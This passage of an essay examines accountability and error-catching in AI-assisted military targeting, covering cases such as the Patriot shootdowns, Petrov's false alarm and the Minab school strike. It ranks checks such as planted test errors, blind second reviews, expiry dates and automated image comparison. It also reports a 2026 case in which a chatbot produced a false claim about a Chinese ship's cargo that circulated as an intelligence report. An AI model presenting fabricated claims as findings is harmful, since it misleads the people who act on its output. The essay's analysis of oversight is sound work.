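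The 2003 Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 fits this description well. The army's board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had moments to recognise a false track, although other people had chosen the automatic mode and the short training. A targeting officer who approves a strike on the wrong building after 20 seconds with an outdated file could be in the same position. Everyone who supplied the file, the software and the schedule can cite the officer's signature as evidence that a human made the decision.

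Some operators who take the blame for an error had a real chance to notice it. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes, for example, had the aircraft's correct altitude on his own console. To test whether an operator had such a chance, investigators could show the recorded screens to other trained crews, mixed in with ordinary cases and with the same time limit. If most of them also missed the error, punishing the original operator would probably not prevent another.

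The usual reply to Elish's argument is that responsibility belongs with commanders, which gives them a reason to insist on proper checks. Commanders can slow the pace, order new images and add staff, which the officer at the screen usually cannot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the view that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for its precautions, but objects that criminal law requires intent. Intent is hard to show when a jammed drone picks its own target out of sight.

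A person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, but an honest mistake is still difficult to prosecute. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilian objects intentionally. Just Security argues that an outdated database entry falls well short of intent. It also doubts that commanders would be liable for their subordinates, because they would have to know of the violation or consciously disregard clear information. The statute in fact applies that test to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. This lower standard helps little here, because the subordinates must first have committed a crime, and an officer who sincerely believes a school is a barracks probably hasn't.

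Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. For Minab, it isn't publicly known which agency had to keep the entry up to date. The law also covers only people in uniform, not civilian analysts or company engineers. If commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence, as CNN later reported, the case against them would be stronger than the one against whoever prepared the file.

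A state remains responsible for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, but a strike that nobody complains about may never trigger that duty.

Commanders therefore have the least incentive to prevent the errors that are hardest to discover. Suppose that 1% of targets are wrong and that an extra check would catch half of these errors. If investigators discover one wrong strike in ten, and half of those discoveries lead to a penalty, an extra check spares the commander a penalty once in 4,000 times (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5). If investigators discovered every wrong strike, the check would spare the commander a penalty once in 400 times. Every check, however, causes a delay that the commander's superiors can see. Harsher penalties would strengthen the incentive to check, but would also give commanders more reason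 not to look for mistakes after a strike.

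## Measures meant to catch errors before release, and the evidence for them

In two well-known cases, people caught a machine's mistake before it led to an attack. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles. In spring 2026 US officials called off a plan to board a Chinese ship after they found that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

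Petrov had only minutes to decide, and an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later said that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it", as the National Security Archive recounts. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two reasons for his doubt besides the small number of missiles: he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar could not have detected missiles until some minutes later, so the lack of a detection proved little at first. Petrov's reasoning also depended on the false alarm being small, because a fault that showed 500 missiles would have matched what he expected of a real attack.

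Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the ship case public in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article based on four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) summarises the events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look as reliable as any other report.

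Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN passage saying that officials "dug deeper" only shortly before the planned operation. Their reason for doing so is not publicly known. If a routine final review exposed the mistake, other forces could adopt that review. If somebody happened to be suspicious, the case mainly shows how close a false report can come to being acted on. Keating thinks it looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but that depends on whether the analyst had evidence that contradicted the chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and that US Central Command (CENTCOM) did not immediately comment.

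A force can't rely on having an officer like Petrov on duty. The table ranks eight more systematic measures by the strength of the public evidence that they prevent mistaken attacks. The ranking is a judgment, and a measure can rank low because nobody has published a good test of it.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planting known errors | Experiments on similar search tasks |
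| 2 | Diverting a weapon after release | One well-documented success in combat |
| 3 | A second reviewer with separate sources | Individual cases, no trial |
| 4 | Limits on area, duration, target type and tempo | One wartime rule with an unclear effect |
| 5 | Crew training | Experiments with mixed results |
| 6 | Software that abstains | Mathematics that holds only in familiar conditions |
| 7 | Automatic comparison with maps and recent images | Argument only, though CENTCOM has adopted a form of it |
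| 8 | Expiry dates on target data | Argument only |

### Planting known errors

Some airport X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine displays a message that it was a test. If not, it records a miss and notifies the screener. A military could test the people who review target files in a similar way. It could write a file that lists a known school as a barracks and add it to the reviewers' queue.

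Planted files make errors less rare, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and that the reviewer is the fairly skilled one from the earlier signal-detection example (*d* = 2.5), who tries to make as few mistakes as possible. Adding 89 planted errors raises the share of wrong files from 2% to 10%, which lowers the score at which the reviewer rejects a target:

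cut-off with 2% wrong = 1.25 + 0.4 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 2.81

cut-off with 10% wrong = 1.25 + 0.4 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.13

The reviewer then approves about 7 of the 20 real errors instead of 12, but rejects about 16 sound targets instead of 2. Reviewing the planted files takes about 15 hours, at ten minutes each.

They also measure how many errors reviewers miss. If the reviewer catches 67 of the 89, the detection rate is about 75%, with a plausible range of 65% to 83%. A force could get this figure without investigating any strikes. Publishing it might also give reviewers a reason to slow down, whereas productivity targets, as Gaube and colleagues point out, can reward them for accepting a machine's output quickly.

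The best evidence comes from experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, who had earlier found that volunteers often overlook rare tools in cluttered images. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep catching rare ones afterwards. However, the volunteers searched pictures rather than reading files. Results from airports are less encouraging. In 2015, after US checkpoints had used planted images for years, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers hid the items on their bodies, so the X-ray screeners were not responsible for every failure.

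No military seems to have published a trial of planted errors in targeting. The obvious danger is that someone treats a planted file as real. The false report about the Chinese ship spread partly because it looked normal, and a planted file has to look normal too. The software would need to reliably stop the file's coordinates from reaching any weapon. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, and organisers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

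### Diverting a weapon after release

The F-15E crew that steered a weapon away from a church in Kosovo had a new picture of the target, a working link to the weapon and an empty field nearby. Their single case shows that a check after release can work, but not how often it would.

Longer flights leave more time to recheck the target after launch. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it takes about 55 minutes to cover 800 kilometres. Staff could use that time to photograph the target again and compare the picture with the target file. But someone has to keep checking while the crew may already be preparing the next launch.

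The link costs money, and an enemy can jam it. Supervisors may also approve targets more readily if they expect somebody to catch mistakes later. A late picture helps only if it shows the error, and a school whose pupils are all indoors may look like an office block from above.

### A second reviewer with separate sources

Because reviewers who rely on the same false target file can all make the same mistake, a second reviewer should work from other evidence. Staff could give that person only the coordinates, ask what the building is used for, and compare the answer with the target file. A reviewer who hasn't seen the building labeled "barracks" is less likely to interpret an ambiguous image that way.

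The evidence consists of individual cases, such as Petrov's. The strike group's lawyer who spotted the USS Gettysburg's mistake in 2024 also had a separate view of the contact. The lawyer's warning was the first clear one from outside the cruiser, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, but it came too late to save the first of the two jets because the ship fired at both within about a minute.

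If a blind second review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 13 analysts working a 40-hour week. Adding a second reviewer can also weaken the first one's sense of responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. This was a paper exercise rather than a trial, but it supports giving each reviewer a different task. A good enough decoy can still fool two separate sources, and a review can't detect changes that happen after it is completed, such as a family moving in the next day.

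### Limits on area, duration, target type and tempo

Limits on a weapon or a campaign reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. If a model labels 1% of ordinary trucks as rocket launchers, it will produce an average of 0.5 false labels when a drone searches a valley with 50 trucks, and about ten when the drone searches a district with 1,000. A shorter search also gives fewer trucks time to drive into the area. However, launchers outside the permitted area or time will escape.

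Limits on target type are less dependable because the system may misclassify the target. A rule that let Patriot batteries fire automatically only at ballistic missiles would not have prevented the 2003 shootdown of the American F/A-18, because the system had generated a false ballistic missile track.

The closest thing to a field test came later in that war, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. The rule's benefits and drawbacks are unclear because it applied only briefly and there were no ballistic missiles to stop during that time.

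A tempo limit would cap the number of strikes at what reviewers can properly check. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that US forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the Iran war, an average of 500 a day. A Defense One analysis (2026) argues that the Minab strike shows Maven letting targeting move faster than people can validate its steps. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

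The argument is plausible, but Minab alone can't establish it, since staff had about ten years to correct the entry. A slower campaign would have helped only if they had used the extra time to look for new evidence. No limit on area would have stopped the strike on the school either, because it was aimed at fixed coordinates.

The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary on the war proposes a different limit: a required pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause could stop one faulty database from causing a series of wrong strikes. But it would begin only after somebody had discovered the harm, and the case for it includes no empirical evidence.

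### Training and software that abstains

Training is supposed to teach supervisors when to doubt the machine, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed. In one experiment, telling people how reliable an aid was helped. In another, explaining the aid's mistakes restored people's trust in it even when that trust was unwarranted. The army barely lengthened its crews' training after the Patriot shootdowns, so there was no clear test there either.

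Operators probably benefit more from practicing on cases where the software is wrong than from a lecture on automation bias, because practice shows them what they missed. This training requires instructors, realistic cases and commanders willing to leave experienced operators in their posts. Even a skilled operator cannot detect an error if the evidence on the screen shows no sign of it.

No published military trial seems to have tested software that abstains when it is unsure. The mathematical guarantees behind some methods hold only in familiar conditions, and analysts have to spend time reviewing the images the software refers to them. Abstention also doesn't catch mistakes the software makes confidently or errors caused by out-of-date files.

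### What changed after Minab

Bloomberg reported in September that the military and Palantir had altered Maven in dozens of ways after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of that report, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

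Software can compare a target file with other evidence. It can align pictures of a place from different years and highlight changes, such as a new wall or a painted playground, and it can look up the coordinates on public maps and in business listings. Both methods could have raised doubts about the Minab school, which had new entrances, coloured walls and a website.

That is easy to see in hindsight, because the journalists who found the website already knew which building to search for. A force has to run the check on every target and deal with all the false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 buildings on a list have changed use, and that the software flags 90% of those and 20% of the others:

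flags = (0.9 × 10) + (0.2 × 990) = 9 + 198 = 207

Only 9 of the 207 flags, or about 4%, point to a real error. If staff spend an hour on each flag, they find nine of the ten errors in 207 hours, about a week's work for five analysts. If they get used to dismissing flags, they may find far fewer. This is a realistic worry, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

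Nobody has published figures on how many outdated entries the new version of Maven finds or how many false alarms it produces. The developers could measure both fairly easily by running the software on a copy of the prewar target data, with other buildings added whose change of use is certain. The school alone would be a poor test, because the developers designed the changes to the software with it in mind.

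Some errors would still get through. A clinic can open inside a barracks without changing the roof, and an enemy can add a false school to a public map to protect a real headquarters. Maven cannot correct the official database, so a building that an analyst rejects could appear on the next list if nobody fixes its entry. It is unclear whether the changes include a link that would bring up notes like the one from 2019 about Minab.

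### Whether AI can check AI

An AI check can be independent if it uses new evidence. If Maven reads the same database entry twice, or a second language model reads Maven's summary of it, the result still rests on one source. If the same software compares the entry with last week's satellite image, it may catch an error in the entry. Using a different model helps catch mistakes specific to the first model, but it helps less if developers trained both on the same images.

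Adding more models, like adding more human reviewers, cannot catch errors that don't show up in the maps and images they all check. To catch those errors, someone would have to consult another source, such as a person who lives nearby.

The analyst in the Chinese ship case used AI twice, but the second use only reformatted the first answer and didn't check it. Asking the chatbot to list the passages that supported its claim about the cargo, and then reading the originals, would have been more useful. CNN found that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so whether anyone does this may depend on the unit.

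One advantage of automated checking is that software can examine the thousandth file as thoroughly as the first. But reviewers may check less carefully themselves once they know that software has already examined the files. The organisers could test this by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch with and without the automated check.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date would block a target once its supporting evidence reached a set age. If 1% of the buildings in a database changed use each year, about 10% of ten-year-old entries would be wrong, compared with about 2% of two-year-old ones. Re-verifying 13,000 entries every two years at an hour each would take 6,500 hours a year, the work of about four full-time analysts. The actual database may be much larger, but the work would grow only in proportion to its size.

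An expiry date must be based on the age of the evidence, not the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and each review would have extended an expiry date counted from the latest sign-off. Reviewers reportedly used images about seven years old, so a two-year limit on images would have forced them to get new ones. They might still have overlooked the playground, because an expiry date does not specify what reviewers should look for.

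There seems to be no published trial of a hard block on old target data. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Iran war, which suggests that a warning is not enough, but a commander in a hurry may also demand a way around a block. Expiry dates do not catch entries that were wrong from the start or buildings whose use changed recently. Data on a mobile launcher's location would need to expire within minutes.

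### The case against delay

Nearly all these measures take time, and delay can also cost lives. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that AI helps leaders "make the right decisions faster than the enemy", as Harding reported. If a rocket launcher escapes while an analyst checks an image, its next salvo may kill the people the check was not meant to protect. Suppose that launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The share that leaves during a check is:

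share lost = 1 − e^(−length of check ÷ 30 minutes)

A two-minute check loses about 6% of the launchers, and a ten-minute check loses 28%. If 5% of the launcher labels are wrong and the longer check catches most of these errors, a commander could reasonably choose either check, depending on how many people a launcher is likely to kill and who is near the mislabeled targets.

Waiting to be certain of a target endangers one's own forces most immediately at sea and in air defence, where a crew may be killed before it is certain. Before the Gettysburg shot down the Navy jet, its strike group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and attack drones, according to Janes. A cruise missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, and a ballistic missile at 2,000 metres a second covers 100 kilometres in 50 seconds.

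This argument is much weaker for a list of fixed buildings. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" in the Iran war. Nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A high strike rate is therefore not enough to justify skipping checks, though this does not prove that slower targeting would have worked better.

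| Engagement | Time to check | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Building on a prepared target list | Days to years | New images, a blind second review, expiry dates |
| Cargo ship at sea | Usually hours or days | Reading the original intelligence, asking another agency |
| Mobile rocket launcher | Minutes | A live picture, a map of protected sites, diversion after release |
| Cruise missile approaching a ship | One or two minutes | A quick look at height, course and identification |
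| Ballistic missile | Often under a minute | Mostly checks made beforehand |

A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, so US forces could probably have followed the Chinese vessel for several more hours while officials traced the claim about its cargo. When crews have only seconds, they have to do most of the checking in advance. The Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Testing it at the start of the watch, with a warning on the display if the equipment failed the test, would have taken no time from the engagement.

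Commanders can also divide a target list by urgency. On the first day of a war, they may need to hit air-defence radars and missile launchers before the enemy can use them. A minor building at a naval base can usually wait a day for a new photograph. If it really is a military building, the delay will usually make little difference.
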